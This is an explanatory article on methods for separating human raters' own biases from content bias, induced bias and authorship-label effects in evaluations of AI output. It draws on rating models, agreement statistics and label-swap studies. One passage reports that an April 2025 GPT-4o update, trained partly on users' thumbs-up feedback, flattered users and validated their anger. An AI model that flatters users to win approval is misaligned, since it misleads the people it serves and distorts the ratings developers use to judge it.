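# Separating raters' own biases from biases produced by AI in human evaluations of generated content

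## What a human rating of AI output is made of

In human evaluation of generated content, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or an image. Each rater gives the item a score or a label. The people running the evaluation usually average the scores and treat the result as a fact about the AI system, although part of the average reflects the raters rather than the system.

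Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the political slant of the answers. One question was whether the country should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an Alibaba model's reply, which favoured abolition on the grounds that execution gives nobody a second chance. The reply mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning.

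The average rating combines several possible influences. The most obvious is that the answer does lean left, which its omissions support. A panel full of supporters of capital punishment would also probably score almost any abolitionist answer as left-wing. Some raters may have already believed that all chatbots lean left, and scored the chatbot's reputation more than its words. A persuasive answer can also shift a reader's sense of where the middle lies, so that the reader reports less slant than the text contains. According to Harrison, Hall concedes that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that what is factually correct may not seem neutral to users.

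### Bias in the output and bias in the rater

A rater's predisposition is what he or she would have brought to the task whatever the AI did, such as political views, stereotypes, strictness or distrust of AI. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) has an example from DIVE, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images. On a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), Black raters gave a mean harm score of 1.20 and White raters 0.77. When raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image, the means were 1.35 and 1.15, less than half the gap. A predisposition is not necessarily an error, since Black raters may notice a racial insult that White raters overlook, which would make the higher score the better one.

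Content bias is a slant, stereotype or error in the AI output itself. Induced bias is a change in the rater's judgement that comes from seeing the AI's output or advice. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), for example, measured how far people's ratings of an answer's plausibility moved after they read a language model's rationale.

The phrase "bias produced by AI" can mean either content bias, which is a slant in the output, or induced bias, which the output creates in raters. A rater who marks down a sexist story for its sexism has detected content bias, and the judgement is sound. A rater who reads fifty such stories and begins to find them normal has acquired an induced bias, and will score the next one too generously. Induced bias can therefore keep raters from noticing content bias. Developers can retrain a model to remove content bias, but addressing induced bias means changing what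 raters see and when they see it.

The last component is the source effect, the change in a rating that comes from what the rater hears or believes about who made the content, when the content itself stays the same. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people preferred literary text when it was labelled as human-written (Cohen's h = 0.28, a standardised difference between two proportions, where 0.2 counts as small). Thirteen language models acting as judges all showed the same preference more strongly than the people did.

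### A rating as a sum

Statisticians handle this mixture by writing each rating as a sum of parts. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, began with four: an overall mean, an effect of the rater, an effect of the item and a remainder. Separating raters' biases from the AI's takes three more:

Rᵢⱼ = μ + qⱼ − sᵢ + fᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ + aᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

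Here Rᵢⱼ is the score that rater i gives to item j, and μ is the mean over all raters and items. The quality or slant of the item itself, including any content bias, is qⱼ. Severity, sᵢ, is the rater's tendency to score the same items lower than other raters do, so it is subtracted. The fit term, fᵢⱼ, is the rater's response to a particular item. For example, a gun owner may mark down an answer on gun control but no other answers. The effect of the rater's belief about the source is bᵢⱼ, and the effect of exposure to the AI, or induced bias, is aᵢⱼ. Noise, eᵢⱼ, includes misclicks and the effects of tiredness. Predisposition has no separate term. Strictness is part of sᵢ, political views mostly affect fᵢⱼ, and distrust of AI affects bᵢⱼ once the rater thinks an AI wrote the text.

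Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that two models of identical quality may get different ratings simply because one rater is harsher than another. They correct for this with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity alongside the quality of each output.

Human judgements outside AI can also be divided into severity, fit and noise. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes the work of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who call the equivalents level noise (some judges sentence more harshly than others), pattern noise (underwriters price one particular policy differently) and occasion noise (a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days). Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about one quarter of a performance review relates to actual performance.

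Trained raters with a narrow task can do much better. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings of how appropriate second-language speakers' responses are, splits the variance of the human scores into 0.871 (62 per cent) for differences between responses, 0.145 (10 per cent) for severity, and 0.391 (28 per cent) for fit and noise together. If every rater scores every response, each rater's severity affects all the responses equally and drops out of the comparison. The reliability, meaning the share of the remaining variance that reflects real differences between responses, is then 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the mean of three. Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel, but it does not reduce a bias that all three share.

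The size of the predisposition terms depends on what people rate. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of 150 prompts, or user requests to a chatbot, from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent of the variance. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model included combinations of traits. Raters may matter more than these percentages suggest. The prompts ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so most of the variation had to lie between prompts, as Li and colleagues note, and a questionnaire captures only some of what a person brings to the rating. The shares could look quite different if people rated a set of near-identical answers on abortion.

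### One gap, two explanations

The ratings in the table are invented. Raters score two chatbots, A and B, for fairness from 1 (very slanted) to 7 (perfectly fair). Raters 1 and 2 score only chatbot A, and raters 3 and 4 score only chatbot B. The figures in brackets are the scores each rater would have given the other chatbot, which nobody collected.

| Invented ratings | Raters differ: chatbot A | Raters differ: chatbot B | Chatbots differ: chatbot A | Chatbots differ: chatbot B |
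|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | (6) | 6 | (4) |
| Rater 2 | 5 | (5) | 5 | (3) |
| Rater 3 | (4) | 4 | (6) | 4 |
| Rater 4 | (3) | 3 | (5) | 3 |
| Mean of collected scores | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean of all scores | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The collected scores are the same in both halves, with chatbot B trailing by two points. In the half where the raters differ, the chatbots are equally fair, and B trails because its raters are stricter. In the half where the chatbots differ, the two pairs of raters are equally strict, and B trails because it is more slanted. A source effect of two points would also produce these scores if raters 3 and 4 had read beforehand that chatbot B was biased. No analysis of the four scores can show which explanation is correct, so whether evaluators can tell them apart depends on how they collect the data.

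### Designs that separate the terms

Random assignment lets chance decide which rater gets which condition. With enough raters, every group ends up with roughly equal proportions of strict and lenient people, Democrats and Republicans, enthusiasts and sceptics, and people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Severity and fit then average out to about the same value in each group, and the remaining difference comes from whatever the experimenter varied. Assigning several hundred raters by coin toss would have fixed the invented study, but with four raters, chance could easily have put both strict ones in the same group. Experimenters can randomise a label, an item or a piece of advice, but not a rater's party or race, so a gap between Democrats and Republicans could always come from something else that differs between the two groups.

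To measure induced bias, researchers need a no-AI control, in which comparable raters do the same task without seeing the AI's output or advice. Because both groups have similar predispositions, the difference in their scores estimates the exposure term. This works when the task exists without the AI, as with labelling a news article or choosing between job applicants. When raters are scoring the AI's answer itself, no such control is possible, because nobody can score an answer without reading it. Researchers must instead compare altered versions of the answer or measure raters' opinions before and after they read it.

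A crossed design combines every level of one factor with every level of another. In the study by Li and colleagues, all 100 raters judged all 150 prompts, for 15,000 ratings in total, so a strict rater lowered the scores of all prompts alike. Saakyan and colleagues compared eight safety datasets and found that some were far from crossed. In CulturalFrames, the raters from each culture judged a separate set of items. In PRISM, each chatbot conversation was rated only by the person who had held it, so a low score may reflect a harsh rater or a bad conversation.

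Having every rater score every item (full crossing) is expensive, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish require only enough overlap to link raters and items. That link is missing when one group of raters scores only items that no one else scores. Even with full crossing, fit and noise can't be separated unless the raters score some items twice.

The terms in the sum also don't always add up independently, because the effect of the AI can depend on the rater's predisposition. This is called an interaction. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more negative attitude to AI changed the labels more often, including labels that were right, while those who liked AI left more errors in place. A single figure for the effect of the AI suggestions would describe neither group well.

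Beliefs about the source can also change the size of the exposure term. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) led some participants to think that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. A manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants took in what the experimenter varied, confirmed that both Democrats and Republicans had picked up this belief. ChatGPT was then less able to persuade them.

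Small studies can easily miss interactions, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists. Saakyan and colleagues tested for a different kind of interaction, in which a rater's culture alters the effect of age, gender or ethnicity on safety ratings, and found it in only one of their eight datasets. That dataset, D3, had the most ratings and was the only one to balance age and gender within each cultural zone, which they suggest may be why the effect appeared there.

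### What agreement between raters can show

Evaluators often report an agreement statistic as their check on quality: a number for how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. For two raters who sort items into categories, the usual choice is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at his or her own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

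*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) includes a case that shows why the correction matters. The two "raters" were programs that flag controversial questions before a chatbot answers them, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Both programs flagged 64 of the 7,795 questions and both passed 6,720, so pₒ = 6,784 / 7,795 = 0.870. One program flagged 1.1 per cent of the questions and the other 13.5 per cent, so pₑ = 0.011 × 0.135 + 0.989 × 0.865 = 0.857. Kappa is therefore 0.013 / 0.143, or about 0.09. The 87 per cent agreement is barely more than chance would produce, because both programs passed most of the questions.

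Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kraus and Kroll used it for a survey in which 80 people each judged ten of 50 questions, and got 0.21.

Low agreement between raters has several possible causes. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for news passages that may trigger cognitive biases, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.47 on "negativity bias". One marked it in 24 articles and the other in 11, so much of the disagreement came from a difference in severity. Kraus and Kroll add that the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. But if they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist,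 each has drawn on personal experience and belief, and the difference is worth keeping.

High agreement is more misleading than low agreement because it looks like success. Kappa and alpha measure only differences between raters, so they miss a bias that all the raters share. That bias is instead counted as part of the item's apparent quality or the overall mean. Raters who all hold the same stereotype will agree closely, and raters who have all seen the same misleading AI suggestion may agree even more closely. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA team that worked so hard to reach agreement in coding television violence that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

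Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed that a kappa of 0.8 does not guarantee that labels are fit for use, although computational linguists had long treated it as proof. If the remaining disagreement follows a pattern, a machine-learning model learns the pattern as though it were real, and its test results look better than they should.

### Who relies on these ratings

Model developers train on human ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an additional reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three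 days later. In the sum, a chatbot that adapts to each user raises the fit term for all of them, and the resulting rise in the average rating looks the same as a rise in quality.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires US federal agencies to write "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate it. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Each staff report is a rating by one person whose own biases are unknown.

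In audits of racial or cultural harm, the result can depend on who is on the panel. Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four groups by the prevailing values of their countries. They estimated that in most of the datasets they could test, roughly one item in ten was considered unsafe by exactly one group. A panel without that group would have rated the item safe.

Researchers who label text, for example to measure how rational the arguments in a debate are, use human ratings as the standard for testing AI annotators. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that the AI annotators agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and that picking the model that best overlapped with those labels did not reduce the bias.

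## The same text under a "human" or an "AI" label

The source effect is the easiest part of a rating to isolate because an experimenter can change the stated author without changing the text. Any resulting difference in scores cannot be due to the text.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, did this with three kinds of human-written text: 200 introductions to Wikipedia articles, 200 summaries of news stories and 200 persuasive paragraphs. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1) each wrote a more readable version of every introduction, another summary of every story and another argument for the position in every persuasive paragraph, which gave 600 pairs for each task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then chose the better text in each pair.

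The workers saw the pairs in one of three conditions. In the blind condition the texts were called "1" and "2", and workers guessed which one a human had written before choosing. In the correctly labelled condition the texts were labelled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and in the third condition those labels were swapped. Three workers judged each pair in each condition, for 16,200 judgements in all. Zhu and colleagues count judgements rather than people, but no worker could judge more than three pairs in a condition, so at least 600 people must have taken part in each condition of each task.

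In the blind condition, workers picked the wrong author 49.9 per cent of the time for the Wikipedia introductions and 50.1 per cent for the persuasive paragraphs, about what guessing would produce. For the news summaries they were wrong 43.1 per cent of the time, so the paper's statement that raters could not tell the texts apart is a little too strong for that task.

The labels made a large difference. One pair of summaries covered a news story about the Mexican navy finding nearly a ton of cocaine inside frozen sharks. All three workers who saw the correct labels preferred the human summary, while three other workers who saw the labels swapped all preferred Claude's. Zhu and colleagues chose this pair as a striking case, but the averages show an effect in the same direction.

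### Two estimates from one set of choices

The study crosses the true author with the stated author, so the same choices yield both a text effect (how far people prefer one text whatever its label) and a source effect. Let h₁ be the percentage of judgements that favoured the human-written text under correct labels, and h₂ the percentage under swapped labels. Then

source effect = (h₁ − h₂) / 2

text effect in favour of the AI = 50 − (h₁ + h₂) / 2

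The human-written text is labeled "human" in one condition and "AI" in the other. The average of its share of raters' choices in the two conditions shows how raters judged the text with the effect of the labels cancelled out, and half the difference measures the effect of the labels. For the Wikipedia introductions, the share was 64.8% under the "human" label (h₁) and 31.6% under the "AI" label (h₂), so the label effect was 16.6 points. The average was 48.2%, which puts the AI versions 1.8 points ahead of an even split.

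The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the human-written text in each condition, then the two effects, in percentage points, calculated from those shares.

| Task | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Text effect (towards AI) | Source effect (towards "human") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 1.8 | 16.6 |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 7.9 | 18.7 |
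| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 2.4 | 16.1 |

The source effect is two to nine times the size of the text effect. An evaluator who ran only the correctly labelled condition would have concluded that people write better summaries than AI does, even though the workers slightly preferred the AI's summaries.

The paper's abstract puts the preference for text labelled human at over 30 per cent. The percentages in its results are relative increases. For rephrasing, the rise from 48.8 to 64.8 is 16 points, or 33 per cent of 48.8.

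The blind condition provides a check on the calculated text effect because the workers saw no labels. In that condition, the AI texts led by 1.2 points for rephrasing, 5.0 for summaries and 1.1 for persuasion, close to the calculated figures but a little lower. The workers' own guesses about authorship may explain the 2.9-point gap for summaries. They identified the human summary 57 per cent of the time, which would have given the human summaries about 2.6 extra points if a guess had as much influence as a label. The gap could also be due to chance.

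Zhu and colleagues suspect that "human ego" causes the source effect, but say that this needs further study. The effect was largest in the summary task, where workers had the full article and could check the summary against it. This is evidence against the more charitable explanation that workers feared made-up facts.

The paper does not describe assigning workers to conditions at random, so the comparison assumes that similar people signed up for each. The text effect includes every difference between the texts, including length. The AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, so people may have liked the extra detail.

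A forced choice between a "human" and an "AI" text also can't show whether raters reward the human label or punish the AI one, because either would produce the same 16.6 points. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and Gosline that could separate the two, and it found favouritism towards people rather than aversion to AI. Participants rated content more highly when they believed a human expert had made it, while knowing that AI was involved hardly changed their ratings.

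### Short stories with the wrong author

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had readers score a single story instead of choosing between two. In the first study of their preprint, *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read either a human-written or an AI-generated story. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, so the study covered all four combinations of true and stated author. The AI-generated stories scored higher for quality and for how absorbing they were. Both scores were also higher when readers believed that the author was human.

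With four groups, the text effect is the average score of the two groups that read an AI-written story minus the average of the two that read a human-written one. The source effect is the average of the two groups with the "human" label minus the average of the two with the "ChatGPT" label. The design can also reveal an interaction, for instance if the label mattered more for the AI-written stories. The forced choices in the study by Zhu and colleagues could not reveal one, because the two texts always had opposite labels.

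The journal *Judgment and Decision Making* published the research in August 2026. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the 1,682 readers rated AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement than human-written ones. AI stories that readers believed to be human work scored highest, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). This is the expected result if the effects of text and label simply add up, since these stories combine the more popular text with the more popular label.

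False labels work only if readers believe them, and readers would not believe a "human" label on an obviously machine-made text. In two further studies in the preprint, 905 adults read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each, but did no better than chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did somewhat better, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not.

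The text effect has not always favoured AI. In 2024 Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu gave people two versions of the same stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* reports that readers disliked stories they thought were AI-written, whoever had written them, but that the AI's stories were also less engaging. The studies used different stories and readers, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with models having improved while readers' attitudes stayed much the same.

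Attitudes may also change. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans found a similar penalty for creative writing that readers believed to be AI-made. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the penalty as very hard to overcome. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the researchers leave open whether it will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common. A correction for the source effect estimated this year could therefore be wrong in a few years.

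### When raters guess the author

Some studies attach no label and ask raters who they think wrote the text. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, used 60 scenarios. Some were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, either "impersonal", such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, or "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. People and two versions of GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, answered each scenario with a yes or no and a reason.

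A new group of 230 people read these answers. For each one, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with it. They earned five cents for every correct guess. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the AI answers came from the older version and 71 per cent when they came from the newer one.

Raters agreed more with the answers humans had actually written to everyday questions (Cohen's d = 0.58, where d is a difference in standard deviations), but more with the AI's answers to personal dilemmas (d = 0.49). They agreed more with the answers they thought were human in all three scenarios, with a d of 0.67 for everyday questions, 0.31 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 for personal ones.

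This second set of figures does not establish a source effect, because raters guessed who wrote each answer, and no experimenter assigned those guesses. A rater may have guessed that an AI wrote an answer because they disliked it. Suppose someone reads 100 answers, agrees with 50 and disagrees with 50, and only then guesses who wrote each one. They guess "human" for 35 of the answers they agreed with and 15 of the answers they disagreed with. They had therefore agreed with 70 per cent of the answers they guessed were human and 30 per cent of those they guessed were AI. This 40-point gap appears even though the rater's beliefs about who wrote the answers did not affect their judgements.

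In their 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia and colleagues raise the possibility that participants agreed with an answer first and then attributed it to a human, to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine. The five-cent bonus gave participants a reason to guess honestly, but it could not remove a sincere belief that bad answers come from AI.

Some of the study's other results bear on whether guessing "AI" lowered agreement or agreement influenced the guess. Raters guessed "AI" more often for answers that were long, had no typing errors or avoided "I", but in the unaltered answers none of these features predicted agreement. Garcia and colleagues infer that style affects agreement only through the guess. But if guessing "AI" lowered agreement, features that prompted the guess should also have lowered agreement, at least slightly. The lack of such a relationship is some evidence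 that agreement influenced the guess, but it is weak, because an effect that passes through two modest steps may be too small for a study of this size to detect.

The results for the personal dilemmas are also hard to explain by a general distaste for AI authorship. The gap in ratings by guessed author (human or AI) was large among raters who saw the older model's answers (d = 0.84) but close to zero among those who saw the newer model's (d = 0.11).

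*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) avoided part of the problem by collecting ratings before mentioning AI. American adults compared ten pairs of moral passages on the understanding that people had written them all. They guessed which passages came from a computer only afterwards. Unless they already suspected AI authorship, their ratings could not include a reaction to it. Any link between a rating and the later guess would then have to come from the rating itself or from something in the text that influenced both.

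### Labels that readers miss

Researchers who assign the labels can tell whether a label changes ratings, but only for people who take the label in. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults in Germany a short text, written by ChatGPT, about diets, supplements or snacks. About half saw a line underneath that reads, in English, "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The rest saw no source.

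Trust in the text, rated from 1 to 7, averaged 5.21 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). The groups' ratings of interest, understanding, intention to follow the advice and willingness to share it differed by at most 0.1 points.

As a manipulation check near the end of the study, König and colleagues asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Only 159 of the 383 people in the labelled group (41.5 per cent) said yes, and 135 of them (35 per cent of the labelled group) named ChatGPT or AI. In the group that saw no source, 6.9 per cent also said yes, so some of the yes answers were probably guesses.

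Unnoticed labels dilute the estimate. If p is the share of people who notice the label, the average difference between the groups is

D = p × N + (1 − p) × U

where N is the label's effect on those who notice it and U its effect on everyone else. If U is zero, then N = D / p. Here D is −0.17 and p is 0.35, so the label would have lowered trust by about 0.48 points among those who noticed it, nearly three times the raw difference. With the looser figure of 41.5 per cent for p, the drop would be 0.41.

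This correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the raw difference runs from about −0.35 to 0.01. Dividing by 0.35 widens it to roughly −0.99 to 0.02, which still includes zero.

Dilution also reduces statistical power. König and colleagues recruited enough people for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Because only 35 per cent noticed the label, it would have needed an effect of about 0.57 on those people to produce 0.2 overall. Detecting an effect of 0.2 among the people who noticed would have required about eight times as many participants, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the share who notice.

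The correction assumes that U, the label's effect on people who could not recall it, is zero. Participants answered the recall question after rating the text and drafting a WhatsApp message about it, so some may have read the label, trusted the text less and then forgotten the label. If the label lowered trust by 0.1 points among those who did not recall it, the estimate for those who did falls from 0.48 to 0.30. A separate study of memory for authorship, *Who—or What—Told You?* by Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, tested with 101 participants whether people spontaneously sort content by whether a human or an AI wrote it.

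Comparing people who noticed the label with people who missed it loses the benefit of random assignment. In the labelled group, those who noticed the AI source were less willing to share the text (3.34) than those who did not (3.83). They also had more education and knew more about nutrition, and such people may share less health advice whatever its source. The whole labelled group averaged 3.65 and the unlabelled group 3.61. On the same assumption that U is zero, the best estimate is that the label made those who noticed it about 0.1 points more willing to share. That estimate is too imprecise to establish an effect in either direction, but the example shows how a predisposition can be mistaken for an effect of the source.

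The labels in the study by Zhu and colleagues were much harder to miss, since they named the two options that workers chose between. That may partly explain why their source effect was so much larger, although they report no manipulation check. The forced choice probably contributed too, because a slight distaste for AI is enough to decide between two almost equally good texts but might barely shift a seven-point rating. Dilution can also affect studies that tell annotators their suggested labels come from an AI.

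### The rater's opinion of the subject

A label that changes how readers rate a text may not change what the text leads them to believe. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labeling public policy messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were. It also cites earlier research in which people's ratings of political content did not necessarily match how far the content persuaded them. Swapping labels therefore provides little evidence about biases produced by AI.

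These comparisons don't measure raters' views on the subject matter. For one of the persuasive topics used by Zhu and colleagues, both texts in each pair argued that banning gas car sales too soon is unrealistic. A worker who wanted an immediate ban would have objected to both but still had to choose one, so the objection cancelled out, just as a strict rater's severity does. This keeps political opinion from distorting the source effect. However, a panel could be indifferent to whether a person or an AI wrote a text and still mark down every argument it disagreed with. To detect that, researchers need to know the raters' views and give them texts that favour different sides.

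## Strict and lenient raters in ratings of AI summaries

Raters' severity does not affect a comparison when every rater scores every output, but evaluators with thousands of outputs can rarely arrange this. They can instead use statistical models to try to correct for severity afterwards. These models estimate each rater's severity from the outputs that other raters also scored, and then adjust the scores.

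Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied such a model to ratings from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of training language models on people's preferences. Fifteen trained raters read summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: human writers, a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article, and 17 versions of language models.

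Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish count 6,312 ratings and 639 articles, and report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. These figures are hard to reconcile, since rating 19 summaries for each of 639 articles would have produced more than 12,000 ratings.

At least two people had rated 371 of the summaries, which allowed a check on agreement. The statistic was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores:

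weighted κ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and Dₑ is the average squared difference expected if their scores were paired at random. Because the differences are squared, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. On accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5 per cent of the time, but most of them gave many 7s, so their scores would often have matched by chance.

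These figures show that the raters disagreed, but not whether some were stricter, some avoided the ends of the scale or all were erratic.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre developed in the 1980s for educational testing, separates these possibilities. It predicts the odds that a rater gives one score instead of the score just below it:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

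Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives summary n a score of k on dimension i, such as coherence. The other terms are:

- θₙ, the quality of the summary, which corresponds to q in the sum in the first section
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the dimension, which is higher if good scores for coverage, say, are harder to get than good scores for coherence
- ρⱼ, the rater's severity, which corresponds to s
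- τⱼₖ, the threshold that this rater sets for moving from score k − 1 to score k

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. A difference of zero logits means that two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and a difference of one logit makes the higher score 2.7 times as likely as the lower.

In an invented example, two raters, one lenient (ρ = −1) and one severe (ρ = 1), score a summary with a quality of 1.5 on a dimension with a difficulty of 0. Both have thresholds of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for the six steps from 1 to 7. For the lenient rater, the log-odds of a 7 over a 6 are 1.5 − 0 + 1 − 2.5 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For the severe rater, they are 1.5 − 0 − 1 − 2.5 = −2, so a 7 is about one-seventh as likely as a 6. Repeating this calculation for every step gives the probabilities of all seven scores.

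| Score for the same summary | Lenient rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 35.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 13.0% |
| 7 | 41.3% | 1.8% |
| Average score | 6.2 | 4.5 |

In practice, the evaluator has to infer quality from the scores. Suppose the lenient rater gives one summary a 6 and the severe rater gives another a 5. The lenient rater would average 6 on summaries with a quality of about 1.2, while the severe rater would average 5 on summaries with a quality of about 2.0. The summary with the lower score is therefore probably better, although two ratings are weak evidence.

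Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured central tendency, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale, by the spread of each rater's thresholds. If the lenient rater's thresholds were twice as far apart, running from −5 to 5, the rater would give this summary a 7 only 3 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. The average score would fall from 6.2 to 5.2 with no change in severity. The researchers found that most of the 15 raters were close to average in severity, while three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept strongly to the middle of the scale.

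### Why raters must overlap

Quality and severity enter the formula only as the difference θₙ − ρⱼ, so adding the same constant to both leaves the result unchanged. The software removes this ambiguity by fixing a zero point, for instance by setting the average severity to zero.

One zero point is enough only if shared summaries connect all the raters. Suppose raters 1 and 2 score only summaries A and B, while raters 3 and 4 score only C and D. The constant can then take one value for raters 1 and 2 and their summaries, and another for raters 3 and 4 and theirs, without changing the predictions. We therefore can't tell from the data whether C and D are better summaries or went to more lenient raters. If rater 2 also scores C, the two constants have to match, which removes the ambiguity. Having three or more raters per summary does not help if the groups share no summaries.

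Their own data have little overlap between raters within each source. They fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources, so only summaries from the same source could connect the raters in a model. The 371 summaries with two or more raters come to about 20 per source. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 links between pairs of raters, and each link consists of two noisy judgements. The software can make up for missing links by assuming that every rater received summaries of similar quality, but the correction then depends on that assumption.

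### A new ranking on an uncertain scale

Google's T5, a model trained on news summaries, had the highest raw average rating among the language models. Another model trained on news summaries came second, and one that OpenAI had trained on human feedback came third. After the many-facet Rasch adjustment, two of the human-feedback models ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them, and that severe raters, including Rater 10, had lowered the raw average of the larger of the two feedback models.

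There is reason to doubt that rater severity explains the change in ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a simpler statistical model with no terms for raters, and the larger feedback model had already moved up to second place in that ranking. Something other than severity must have caused that part of the change. One possible cause is the conversion to logits, which stretches differences near the top of the scale, where most of the scores lay.

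The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the design. If most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, a severe rater lowered the scores of all 19 sources together, so differences in severity should have had little effect on comparisons between the raw averages. A large correction would make sense only if the missing ratings were concentrated in particular sources.

The separate fits cause a more basic problem, because each has its own zero point. If the severities average zero in every fit, the sources are on the same scale only if the panels that scored them were equally strict. If the summaries' qualities average zero in every fit, all the sources have the same average by construction, and any ranking of them is noise. The paper does not state which rule the software followed, and readers cannot assume that the 19 averages share a zero point.

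Separate fits also give each rater up to 19 severity estimates instead of one. Suppose Rater 10 dislikes the terse style of the feedback models. Rater 10's low scores for that style then count as severity in those models' fits, and the adjustment removes a genuine judgement about the summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a single model with the source as a further factor, but could not estimate it. A likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one source, so raising a source's effect by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit leaves every prediction unchanged. One could instead fit one model to all the ratings without a source term, then average the estimated qualities for each source. They report no such analysis and describe their results as a proof of concept.

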